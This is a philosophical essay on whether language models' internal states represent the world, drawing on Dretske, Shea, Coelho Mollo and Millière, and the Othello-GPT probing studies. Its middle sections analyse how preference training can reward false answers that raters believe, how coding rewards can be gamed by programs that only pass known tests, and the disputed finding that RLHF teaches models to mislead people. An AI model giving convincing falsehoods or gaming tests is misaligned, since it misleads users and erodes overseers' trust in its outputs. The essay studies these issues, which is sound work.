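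Suppose every answer gets a score of 9 or 10. Without a baseline, each answer the network tried would become more likely, and answers scoring 10 would come to dominate only because their probability increased slightly more each time. With a baseline of 9.5, answers scoring 9 become less likely. The baseline doesn't affect the average change over many trials, but it makes the individual changes much less erratic.

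Now suppose that a network can either give an answer or decline to, and that a weight $v$ connects a state with activation $a$ to the choice to answer. If the probability of answering is $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-va})$, the average change over the two choices is

$$\overline{\Delta v} = \eta\,a\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(R_{\text{answer}} - R_{\text{decline}}).$$

The weight grows if answering brings more reward than declining when the state is active. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when the network makes both choices equally often, and it shrinks towards zero as one choice becomes nearly certain. The formula depends on how the state's activity correlates with reward, and anything that affects the reward can contribute to that correlation.

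### Rewards that come later

As Butlin argued, the image classifier AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for acting on what its states represent. So does DQN, a 2015 network that learned to play Atari video games from pixels and the score.

AlexNet and DQN still learn very differently. AlexNet gets the correct label for each photograph during training, and its guesses don't affect which photograph comes next. DQN gets no such labels for its moves, which do change what appears on the screen. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a position where it can score.

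DQN learns the value of such moves by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. For example, let all the estimates start at 0, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let each adjustment cover half of the difference. If the second of two moves earns 10 points, its estimate rises to 5. The next time the system makes the first move, the difference is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so the estimate for the first move rises to 2.25, although that move has never scored anything.

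Butlin calls such learning sensitive to instrumental value and argues that agency requires it. On this view, DQN counts as an agent but AlexNet doesn't. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't count either, because its choices don't affect the situation it faces next. Language models that have only learned to predict text also don't count, because their outputs never become their inputs during training.

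Preference training may change this. When a chatbot writes a whole answer and then gets a score for it, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so training can make an early token more likely because of what it leads to. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the model on pairs of answers that developers collected in advance. By Butlin's criterion, DPO seems closer to supervised learning, even when it produces chatbots similar to those trained on scores.

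This difference matters more for agency than for content. Both kinds of learning can give a state influence because of what it correlates with, but when reward is delayed, more conditions might explain that influence. A state in DQN might come to control a move because it correlates with the ball's current position or with a chance to score ten moves later.

### True answers and believed answers

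Imagine a network that answers questions about past weather, such as whether it rained in Cairo on a certain day. Raters reward 95 percent of the answers they believe and 5 percent of those they don't. Their beliefs match the truth 90 percent of the time, so they believe 90 percent of true answers and 10 percent of false ones. The chance of reward for a true answer is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86,$$

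and for a false one it is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.14.$$

An answer is therefore rewarded with probability 0.95 if the raters believe it and 0.05 if they don't. The probability is 0.86 for true answers and 0.14 for false ones. Truth makes a large difference to reward, but only because it affects what the raters believe. Among the answers they believe, false ones are rewarded as often as true ones.

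Suppose the network has one state whose activation is 1 if the raters would believe its answer and $-1$ if they wouldn't. A second state's activation is 1 if the answer is true and $-1$ if it isn't. Neither state has any influence at first, so the network answers half the time and declines the other half. Declining earns a reward of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises the weight from the belief state by 0.01125 on average and the weight from the truth state by 0.009. At this stage training recruits both states, and the truth state gains influence 80 percent as fast as the belief state.

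Following the average changes over a longer run gives these results:

| Updates | Weight from belief state | Weight from truth state | Chance of giving a false answer that raters would believe | Chance of giving a true answer that they wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 61% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 3.79 | 1.23 | 93% | 7% |
| 20,000 | 6.26 | 1.12 | 99% | 1% |

The truth state gains most of its influence early. Its influence then stops growing because the network already chooses well nearly every time truth and belief agree, and following the truth loses reward when they disagree. The weight from the truth state eventually settles near 1.1, while the weight from the belief state continues to grow. The truth state still favours true answers, but the belief state outweighs it when the two conflict.

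This network as a whole ends up following approval, but it contains a state that depends on truth. That state gained its influence because true answers received more reward than false ones, which is roughly the history that Dretske's account requires. A network can therefore represent the truth and still give false answers because people will believe them.

The example assumes that the network already has both states. A real network may have no state that follows the raters' beliefs so exactly, and it has access to the weather in Cairo only through text. If the network had only the truth state, training would recruit that state, and the network would never learn to exploit the raters' mistakes.

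### What the state is for

Dretske asks what a state indicated when it gained control of an output. Other philosophers, such as Nicholas Shea, start from the outcome of the behavior and work back to the content. On Shea's view, as Butlin describes it, learning from feedback resembles natural selection in that it preserves features of a system because of their effects, and those features then have the function of producing them.

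Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Butlin mentions a leaking gas hose whose fumes poison everyone who comes to mend it. The leak lasts because it poisons people, but poisoning them is not its function. Shea's account excludes such cases because it only recognizes functions that arise from a few processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback, which enable organisms to bring about outcomes reliably in varied circumstances.

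David Papineau, another defender of this approach, holds that a belief's content is roughly the condition under which the actions it prompts will achieve their purpose. If the purpose of the rat's lever-pressing is to get food, the state that causes the pressing represents that pressing will now bring food. Stich could not see how Dretske would rule out this content in favor of one about the light.

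On this approach, what a state of the weather network represents depends on what the network's answers are for. If they are for getting approval, an answer succeeds when the raters will believe it, so the state behind it is about the raters. If they are for telling people the truth, the state is about the weather.

The comparison with Dretske's bird favors the view that the network's state represents approval rather than truth, because approval drives the network's learning as the foul taste drove the bird's. Each viceroy the bird ate would have weakened its avoidance, which is why *foul-tasting butterfly* seemed a natural content even in the mixed region. But a convincing false answer earns the network the same reward as a true one, and so strengthens whatever produced it.

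One argument for truth as the represented condition is that one outcome often leads to another. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the organs, which helps the animal survive and reproduce. Selection favored hearts only insofar as they contributed to reproduction, but we still say that their function is to pump blood. Similarly, a state might have earned approval *by* making answers true, because raters compared those answers with what they knew. Producing true answers would then be part of the state's function.

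On Shea's theory, a relation between internal states and the world yields content only if it plays an unmediated role in explaining how well the system performs. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, discusses this condition in connection with structural resemblance. Applied to correlations, it favors approval as the content in the weather network if the task is to earn reward, because the correlation with truth then helps only by way of the correlation with belief. If the task is instead to give true answers, the correlation with truth explains success directly, so the condition can't settle the content until something else has settled the task. Søgaard also reports Frances Egan's objection that choosing the unmediated relation seems to involve judgments of simplicity, which a naturalistic theory can't use to fix content.

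It would also be a mistake to pick whichever condition reward follows most closely. Many chatbots get their reward from a reward model instead of directly from raters. If the model's scores match the raters' verdicts 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, reward will follow truth at only about 0.79 against 0.21, but it will follow the reward model's score perfectly. By that standard, every state that reward strengthened would be about the score. The rat's state would likewise be about some chemical change in its brain rather than food or the light.

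A better test is how a particular state came to earn reward. Truth is part of the explanation of the state's influence if the state made answers more accurate and raters noticed the accuracy, but not if it earned reward by making answers longer or more flattering. Two states in the same chatbot could have gained their influence in these different ways, so preference training need not give all of a chatbot's states the same kind of content.

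### Passing the tests

Developers often train coding models without human raters. They run each program the model writes on inputs with known correct outputs, and they reward the model if the program passes these unit tests. "The program passes the tests" then competes with "the program is correct" as the condition that a state in the model comes to represent.

For a sorting task, the tests might consist of three lists. A program that sorts any list passes, but so does one that only stores the sorted versions of those three. Suppose the tests contain no errors, so every correct program passes, and that 20 percent of incorrect programs pass too. The probability of reward is then 1 for correct programs and 0.20 for incorrect ones, while it is 1 for programs that pass and 0 for those that fail. As in the weather example, correctness affects reward only through something closer to the reward,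 in this case passing the tests.

Adding tests makes passing and being correct coincide more often. If the developers generate a thousand new lists for each program, no program can store the answers in advance, and nearly all programs that pass will be correct. An incorrect program's chance of reward might fall to 1 percent. A state that represents correctness would then explain almost as much of the model's success as a state that represents passing, and it would be useful across many more tasks.

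Still, the model might distinguish correct programs from programs that pass the tests. If its input includes the test file, a state could become active when a program produces the listed outputs, whether or not it would work on other inputs. If the model never sees the tests, it will have trouble developing such a state, and correctness may be its best guide to whether a program will pass. The content of a reward-trained state therefore depends on which distinctions the network can make, as well as on what its developers reward.

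### The argument from training for factual accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that preference training can give a language model's states content about the world. They describe a model that has already learned to predict text and follow instructions. Judges compare its answers in pairs and choose between them only by which contains more truth and less falsehood. The developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the chosen answers more likely.

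For a chosen answer $y^{+}$ and a rejected answer $y^{-}$, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move away from it. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability, compared with the original model, and the rejected answer loses it.

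According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this process selects internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model give accurate answers. Carrying that information becomes the states' function. Success then depends on how things are, rather than on which words usually follow which, though the model may still make many mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects on which the judges actually rewarded accuracy, but they think rewarding helpfulness or harmlessness could also have this effect, because both depend on what happens outside the text.

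The argument is right that text prediction and preference training can reward different things. A popular error about Cairo may appear in more texts than the truth does. A model trained to predict those texts should reproduce the error, while a model trained on informed judges' preferences between answers should avoid it.

The step from the judges' standard to the state's function is harder to defend. The loss depends on which answer the judges chose but not on why. Suppose one group of judges tries to pick the more accurate answer and another tries to pick the one that most people would find believable. If they make the same choices, DPO will produce the same weights. A naturalistic theory can't appeal to the first group's intentions to explain why only the model trained on that group's choices has states about the weather.

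The theory can draw on how the judges made their choices. If they looked up each answer in weather records, their choices depended on whether it had rained. Suppose this raises the match between their beliefs and the truth from 90 to 99 percent. In the weather example, the true answer is then rewarded with a probability of about 0.94 and the false one with a probability of about 0.06, so reward follows truth almost as closely as it follows belief. If the judges relied on how confident an answer sounded, its truth may have made little difference to their choices. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion is therefore most plausible for subjects where judges can check the answers, and least plausible for difficult questions where they have to trust the model.

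In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model may track features of the world that matter for its reward but don't correspond to any human concept. For example, a state might respond to some mixture of accuracy, confidence and familiar phrasing. Asking whether such a state represents truth or approval would be like asking whether the frog's state represents an insect or a meal, when the frog may not distinguish the two.

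### Whether so little training could matter

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, "a relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content. GPT-3 was impressive before any fine-tuning, and it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks. People ask whether language models mean anything because the models perform so well, and most of that performance came from pretraining.

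Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning is separate from impressive performance. Simple animals can have states with content, and a complicated system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. Preference training may add little to a model's abilities but still introduce a new standard by which its states succeed or fail.

This is a good reply, and Dretske's rat example supports it. Conditioning changed very little in the rat, but it connected a particular state to pressing the lever because of what that state indicated. Work on backtracking in reasoning models suggests that fine-tuning can do the same with states built during pretraining.

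Grindrod's premise that fine-tuning is marginal has also become less secure, because fine-tuning has made some of the reasoning models discussed earlier far better at mathematics than their base models.

Part of the objection remains, though. If preference training leaves a state and its connections almost unchanged, pretraining still explains nearly all of the state's influence. It would be strange if moving a few weights slightly took the state from having no content to being about rain. Søgaard illustrates this worry with a pretrained model already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes nothing. If only feedback can make a model refer to the world, the fine-tuned copy refers to it and the original doesn't, even though their weights are identical. If both models are then copied many times, nobody can tell by inspection which copies refer to anything.

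A defender can deny that the fine-tuned copy in this story has gained anything, because a state gets its function from feedback that changes or preserves it, and the feedback in a run with no updates did neither. Under the policy-gradient rule, a run normally has no updates only if every reward equals the baseline, in which case the rewards did not distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Søgaard also describes two models that differ by a tiny amount in one weight, where only one has had enough outside influence to count as meaning anything. This case is a problem for a theory with a sharp threshold, but a historical theory can let functions come in degrees. Butlin similarly holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. On such a theory, if preference training explains only a small part of a state's influence, the training is only weak grounds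 for saying that the state is about the world.

Grindrod concludes instead that theories of mental content are the wrong tool. On this view, a language model's words can be meaningful because the model takes part in an existing language, as people do when they use a name that others introduced. This may well explain why "rain" means rain in a chatbot's answer, but it leaves open Dretske's questions of whether an internal state means rain and whether that meaning helps to produce the answer.

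### Whether the link to the world is borrowed

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, an essay published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that preference training selects some internal states over others but asks what it selects them for. Cojocariu contrasts language models with frogs. The frog whose states represent flies also needs to eat them, so it goes hungry if it snaps at shadows.

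In preference training, raters compare a text with what they believe and return a judgment, which reaches the model only as a number. The model is rewarded for producing text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model "borrows its world-connection from the raters" instead of having one of its own.

To illustrate this, Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought along a language model trained on Earth. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" gradually changes to fit the new conditions. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing. On this view, the model tracks text about a world rather than the world itself.

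The Mars story doesn't show that the model's states lack content about the world. A laboratory frog may keep snapping at pellets it can't digest, because its ancestors lived among flies. We say that its state misrepresents the pellets, which requires the state to have content. Likewise, the advice about fresh air is a mistake only if it is about the air outside. A theory that bases content on history predicts that states will go wrong when circumstances change and learning has stopped.

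Borrowing also doesn't always prevent a state from having content. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people who can think about enriched uranium depend on what others have told them. A child who calls a whale a fish and is corrected by a parent may never have seen a whale. The child's state comes to be about whales through the parent, who has read books by people who encountered whales. Cojocariu can answer that the child already has other states that got their content from direct experience, and that language builds on these. This is a real difference, but the answer also needs an argument that content can't pass to a system without such experience.

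The comparison with frogs is more damaging when one considers mistakes. A frog that swallows an indigestible pellet gets no food from it, however convincing the pellet looked. The lack of food corrects the frog even if every other frog makes the same mistake. But when raters believe a false answer, the model gets its full reward, so the raters' errors enter training as successes, and no later step removes them.

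This difference comes from how developers compute the reward, which they could change. For example, they could reward a model that forecasts tomorrow's rain according to the reading on a rain gauge. Training could then correct a mistake even if every rater shared it. Cojocariu would presumably deny that this is enough, because nothing is at stake for the model. But Shea's and Papineau's theories require feedback that depends on the world, and the rain gauge supplies it. Having something at stake is a further condition, which may matter more for desires than for the content of a state that indicates rain.

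### Evidence on truth and approval

If reward follows approval more closely than truth, preference training should sometimes make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training that uses a reward model.

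Wen and colleagues gave people a limited time, for instance 3 to 10 minutes, to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared these judgments with answers known to be right. One task used questions about texts and the other used programming problems. They found that after preference training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the questions and 18.3 percent on the programs, according to a listing of the results.

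A change of this kind would weaken the link that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on. Suppose that in the weather example the share of false answers that raters believe rises from 10 to 34 percent and everything else stays the same. The chance of reward is still 0.95 for an answer the raters believe and 0.05 for one they don't, but the chance of reward for a false answer rises from 0.14 to about 0.36. A model can lower the raters' reliability by learning to produce the mistakes they miss, so their reliability is not a fixed background condition.

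These results are disputed. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a review of the study's code on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the effect to major bugs. According to the review, the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and let the model earn reward in unintended ways unusually easily. The reviewers corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

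The two percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary preference training does. If the reviewers are right, the original models were responding to a badly designed reward. That would still fit the weather example, in which a network follows whatever earns reward even when that differs from the truth. But we still would not know how often a well-designed reward departs from the truth by enough to matter.

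Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026) describes a later study in which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tuned language models to sound warmer. The warmer models tended to soften difficult truths and made more errors. People often like warmth, so a reward based on approval could have a similar side effect. However, the researchers trained for warmth deliberately, so their result doesn't show how much warmth ordinary raters reward or how much that warmth reduces accuracy.

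Both studies measured what models wrote, which can't establish what their internal states represent. After 20,000 updates, the weather network gives nearly every false answer that its raters would believe, but its truth state is exactly as accurate as at the start. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that the network had no such state. To find it, the researcher would need questions the raters get wrong, a probe to see which internal states track the truth on those questions, and an intervention to see whether those states still affect the answers.

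## Whether predicting text is the kind of learning that gives content

GPT-2 had no preference training, so if one of its states means rain, that meaning has to come from pretraining.

### What pretraining has and what it lacks

The rat gets food it needs by acting on its cage. During pretraining, by contrast, GPT-2's predictions don't change the text, and GPT-2 has no needs that a good prediction could satisfy.

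However, pretraining has the elements of recruitment. The network produces an output, the loss scores it, and each update lastingly changes which internal states cause which outputs. The weight from the rain feature to "coat" grew because the feature tended to be active when "coat" came next.

Whether the output is behavior is debatable. Dretske identified behavior with the process in which an internal state causes a movement. The movement doesn't have to achieve anything, so a rat that presses a disconnected lever is still behaving. But GPT-2 doesn't choose a token during pretraining. It produces a list of about 50,000 probabilities, which the training program uses only to calculate the loss. This is more like being inclined to press the lever than pressing it. When someone later uses GPT-2 to write, however, the same weights turn the same states into words. If writing "coat" is behavior,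 then pretraining created the link between state and word that explains it.

Pretraining also resembles the classical conditioning that Lockery and Stich relied on. Pavlov's dogs got their meat whatever they did, just as GPT-2 gets the next token whatever it predicts. Anyone who accepts conditioned salivation as an example of recruitment can't reject pretraining merely because the model's output doesn't affect what comes next.

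Whether a lower loss is a reward is partly a mathematical question. Suppose GPT-2 had to guess one token, picking it at random according to its probabilities, and got a reward of 1 if it matched the token $y$ in the text and 0 if it didn't. The policy-gradient rule would then change the weights, on average over the possible guesses $a$, by

$$\overline{\Delta\theta} = \eta\sum_a p_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a) = \eta\,p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

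Pretraining changes the weights by $\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$. For any one token, the two methods therefore move them in the same direction, but the pretraining step is larger by a factor of $1/p_\theta(y)$. If GPT-2 gives "rain" a probability of 0.20, the pretraining step is five times as large.

A network in the guessing game would have to guess "rain" before it could learn that "rain" was right, just as the rat had to press the lever by chance before it could be rewarded. In pretraining, the network receives the correct token every time, which is more like being shown what to do than being rewarded for doing it. This difference seems small for Dretske's purposes, since either method can strengthen a state's influence because of what the state was correlated with.

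The lack of a need may matter more. Cojocariu argues that theories that base content on selection earned their credibility on animals without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. On this view, the theories lose their explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. But these theories require a standard of success that doesn't already involve content, and a language model has one. It succeeds if it gives a high probability to the next token, just as a frog succeeds if it swallows food. The model's standard involves only text, though, and it is hard to see how that could give a state content about rain.

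### The argument from pretraining

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer this by distinguishing a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. These are broader functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can select internal states for functions that involve the world, even though its immediate standard of success doesn't involve the world.

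The world affects what people write. Narratives, for example, usually mention events in the order they happened. People can also describe the same situation in a huge number of ways, so there are far more texts than situations. A network could store what tends to follow each text, but it would need much less storage if it inferred the situation behind the text and used that to predict what comes next. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this saving favors internal states that track the hidden causes of the text, and these states acquire the function of carrying information about those causes.

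A small example shows how much storage this could save. Suppose there are two kinds of weather, 1,000 sentences that describe each, and 50 words that might come next. A table with a separate probability for every sentence and word needs 100,000 entries. If the network first sorts the sentences by weather and then stores 50 probabilities for each kind, it needs only 2,000 + 100 = 2,100. With $M$ sentences and $k$ possible next words for each kind of weather, the first method needs

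$$\frac{Mk}{M+k}$$

times as many entries as the second. The saving grows with the number of sentences, though it can't exceed $k$.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to a result by Delétang and colleagues that predicting tokens well is mathematically equivalent to compressing text well. The loss for a token, measured in bits, is roughly the length of the code needed to store it, so a better prediction gives a shorter code. They say that the best compression of text about a structured part of the world uses the causal structure that produced the text.

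But the equivalence is about the length of the encoded text, not the size of the network. A network that stored every sentence of its training data could encode those sentences very briefly without tracking the weather at all, and the usual loss doesn't penalize it for storing them separately. Language models are under pressure to find a shorter method because they are generally too small to memorize all their training data and must also predict sentences that weren't in that data. *Representation in large language models* likewise argues that memorization and table look-up can't explain everything these models do, and that some of their processing uses representations.

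Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the representations are about the world. In the example, the network saves storage by sorting sentences into two groups that have different continuations. The groups correspond to wet and dry weather, but the calculation would be the same if they corresponded to two genres of fiction. Another principle that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, the information bottleneck, has the same limitation. A network that follows it looks for an internal state $Z$ that minimizes

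$$I(X;Z) - \beta\,I(Z;Y),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, $I$ measures how much information two variables share, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters compared with compression. For a language model, $X$ and $Y$ are both text. The weather affects the result only by affecting what people write.

A defender can compare the state to a heart, whose function is to pump blood even though pumping was only a means to reproduction. The state's function could likewise be to track the weather, even though training favored the state only because tracking the weather helped to predict text. This comparison supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion better than their own terms do, since "ultimate function" suggests that tracking the world is the goal, when in pretraining it would be the means. The comparison works only if training favored the state because it tracked the weather,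 and not because it tracked some regularity in the text that usually accompanies the weather.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A written record of a game lists only where the players placed their discs, not which discs changed color, so a reader has to work out what the board looks like.

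In 2023, Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a network they trained only to predict the next move in records of Othello games. They trained one version on championship games and another on games that a computer had generated from random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. The top prediction of the version trained on generated games was almost always a legal move. It could hardly have memorized the answers, because when they removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the network still predicted legal moves in those games.

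The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got about 25 percent of squares wrong, hardly better than on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes got only about 5 percent wrong for the network trained on generated games and 12 percent for the one trained on championship games. The extra layer made no difference for the random network, which suggests that the probes weren't working out the board by themselves.

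To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe gave a different color for one of the discs. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, and in those cases the network can't simply have been continuing a different game record.

Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if they look for a different property. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, the network has directions in its activation space for whether a square is "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. Then

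$$m = s\,t$$

is $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on about half of the turns and "yours" on the other half, so a direction that tracks $m$ has about the same average activation for black discs as for white ones. A linear probe can't read off the color, but a probe with two layers can combine $m$ with whose turn it is.

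This may also explain the 25 percent error rate. A linear probe can easily identify the empty squares because, apart from the four starting squares, a square is occupied only if it appears in the game record. If the probe does no better than chance on the colors of the discs, which cover about half the board on average over a whole game, it will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's activations along the direction they had found, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predictions changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training gave these states the function of carrying information about the board. Their accuracy would then depend on the actual game, not just on the words in the record.

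The experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board and uses that information, but weaker evidence that every game record leading to the same board puts the network in the same state. This matters because a state that depends partly on how the players reached a position is not purely about that position. Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed tests of this in 2024. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, a network that tracks only the position should allow the same continuations after both. They tested networks on games, logic puzzles and routes through a city, and found that networks that did well on the usual tests represented the world much less coherently than those tests suggested.

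Othello is also a poor guide to rain, because the moves and the rules together determine where every disc is. Reports of rain don't determine the weather, since it can be dry in Cairo even if every newspaper reports rain. The generated games didn't involve a physical board. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are special in having fixed pieces and strict rules, and they expect pretraining to give states content about the world only in limited domains.

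### Words that go together, beliefs and the world

The opposing view is that pretraining gives a network's states content about text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accepts that content depends on a history of selection but argues that current language models have trouble meeting this condition. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects the states toward what people believe, as expressed in their texts and their judgments of the model's outputs.

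The first half of this conclusion seems to confuse what explains the learning with what the animal or network learns to represent. Dretske's bird learned to avoid monarchs because orange-and-black butterflies often tasted foul. But when it sees a monarch, its internal state represents the butterfly in front of it, not how often such butterflies tasted foul. Likewise, a network may learn to predict "coat" because "coat" often followed "rain" in its training data, but a state that is active for one text and not for another seems to be about something that differs between them. The view would be more plausible if the content were *a text of the kind that "coat" tends to follow*. This is still about text, but the state could then be wrong on a particular occasion, and a state with content must be capable of error.

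The second half suggests a problem for the argument from pretraining as well. People write that it rained because they believe it did, so a writer's belief is also a hidden cause of the text, and a closer one than the weather. Someone who wrongly believes that it rained will write that the streets were wet. A network that predicts what this person writes next will do better by tracking the belief than by tracking the weather. Tracking the hidden causes of text might therefore mean tracking what writers think.

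*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that even where language models have picked up real regularities in the world, they did so by predicting text and not through inquiry governed by truth, which is essential to meaning according to some theories. A person who wrote that it was raining could look out of the window and correct the sentence if it was false, whereas pretraining rewards a network for predicting the sentence whether or not it is true.

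The ICML paper also denies that a system needs states directed at the world to be competent at tasks that concern the world, at least when the competence is understanding. If so, a model's good answers about the weather wouldn't show that its states are about the weather. But then examples of impressive performance can't refute the view, and its supporters need other evidence about what the states represent.

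The same history-based approach has an odd consequence in a case that Coelho Mollo and Millière call Lucky Pre-Training. One model gets both pretraining and preference training. Another gets only pretraining but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the second model's states have only whatever content pretraining could give them. On the ICML paper's view, a state in the first model would be about human beliefs, while the matching state in the second would be about co-occurrence statistics.

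### When a matching structure counts

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by looking at the structure of a network's states. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells are active when the rat is in particular locations, and the connections between these cells reflect which locations are close together. Language models have similar patterns. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the relations between several models' activations for color words matched the relations between the colors themselves modestly but significantly. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations.

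In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams examines such findings and argues that a matching structure isn't enough for representation, because such matches are easy to find between almost any two things. A rat's place cells represent its surroundings only if the rat uses the match, for instance to find the shortest route to a goal. For there to be representation, the system must have a task, its success must depend on a part that resembles something relevant to the task, and it must succeed more when the resemblance is better.

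A match between a model and the world could also be a coincidence. Or the model's structure could match a second structure that itself matches the world and explains the model's success more directly. For example, suppose a language model's internal map of Europe matches the real distances between cities. The model may predict text well because its map matches how writers describe those distances. If most writers thought Lisbon was closer to Paris than it is, a model whose map had the same error would predict their texts better than a model with an accurate map.

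Williams nevertheless takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent the world. Probing a model and finding a map wouldn't establish this. A researcher would also have to find out whether errors in the map cause the model to fail, and what those failures depend on. This is difficult when the model has the usual task of predicting text, because a map with the same mistake about Lisbon as the people who wrote the text would count as a success.

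Correlations between single words and events face a similar problem. Williams points out that people often talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. Someone may write "rain" during a drought, or in a story about another planet. The word is a rather poor sign that it is raining where the writer is, and a network state that tracks the word will be too.

### Meaning inherited from writers

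Even if GPT-2's states are only about text, the words it produces might still mean something. Ants that trace a word in the sand by accident don't say anything, but GPT-2 writes "rain" because of how people have used the word. On one view, its words inherit their meaning from those uses.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that this history can explain how a model's words are connected to things, but warns that it might make reference too thin, just a chain from the model's output to the training data, to someone's use of the word, and finally to an object. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" also has a history that leads back to rain, but playing it doesn't require any state that responds to the weather or to the meaning of the sentence.

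Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that outputs have literal meaning only if the system that produces them has certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. They also reject the reply that a model's words can inherit their meaning from human speakers. Their conclusion concerns only outputs. A rat's state could represent the light before the rat had any intention to communicate, so a lack of such intentions wouldn't show that a network's internal states have no content.

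*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) concludes instead that language models are best understood without assuming that language represents the world. It argues that models have access to truths only through the people who write their training data and judge their answers, and that these people can easily distort the truth. It places truth and reference within the practice of using language. This account fits how a model learns, but the possibility of distortion is weak support for it, because a child misled by a parent about whales still has beliefs about whales, even though they are false.

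Coelho Mollo and Millière use inheritance in a more limited way. They think the writers' contact with the world connects a model's states to it indirectly, and that training must then select those states for carrying information about the world. This meets the naturalistic demand if we can explain the writers' thoughts without mentioning the model. An account of how one system gets its content from another doesn't have to explain how content first arose, but it does have to show that training favored the state because of the information about the world rather than the words that carried it.

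### How to separate text from world

The central disagreement is whether training favored a state because it tracked the world or because it tracked text that happens to track the world. An experiment could test this if the training text sometimes failed to track the world.

Suppose a computer program simulates a town where it rains on half of the days. For each day, it writes a short document that starts with a weather report, which is right 90 percent of the time. The document may then mention wet streets, a canceled match, or both, and it ends with people carrying either raincoats or sunglasses. In the first set of documents, everything after the report depends on the actual weather. Wet streets and a canceled match are each mentioned on 80 percent of wet days and 10 percent of dry days. In the second set, everything after the report depends on the report instead, so each is mentioned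 after 80 percent of reports of rain and 10 percent of reports of dry weather.

Now take a document that reports dry weather but mentions both wet streets and a canceled match. If it comes from the first set, the chance that it rained is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.88.$$

A network trained on the first set should therefore favor raincoats, and one trained on the second set should favor sunglasses. Researchers could train both networks, change their activations to find the state that controls this choice, and see whether that state follows the weather or the report when the two differ. If even the first network's state followed the report, that would count against the argument from pretraining, because tracking the weather would have led to better predictions.

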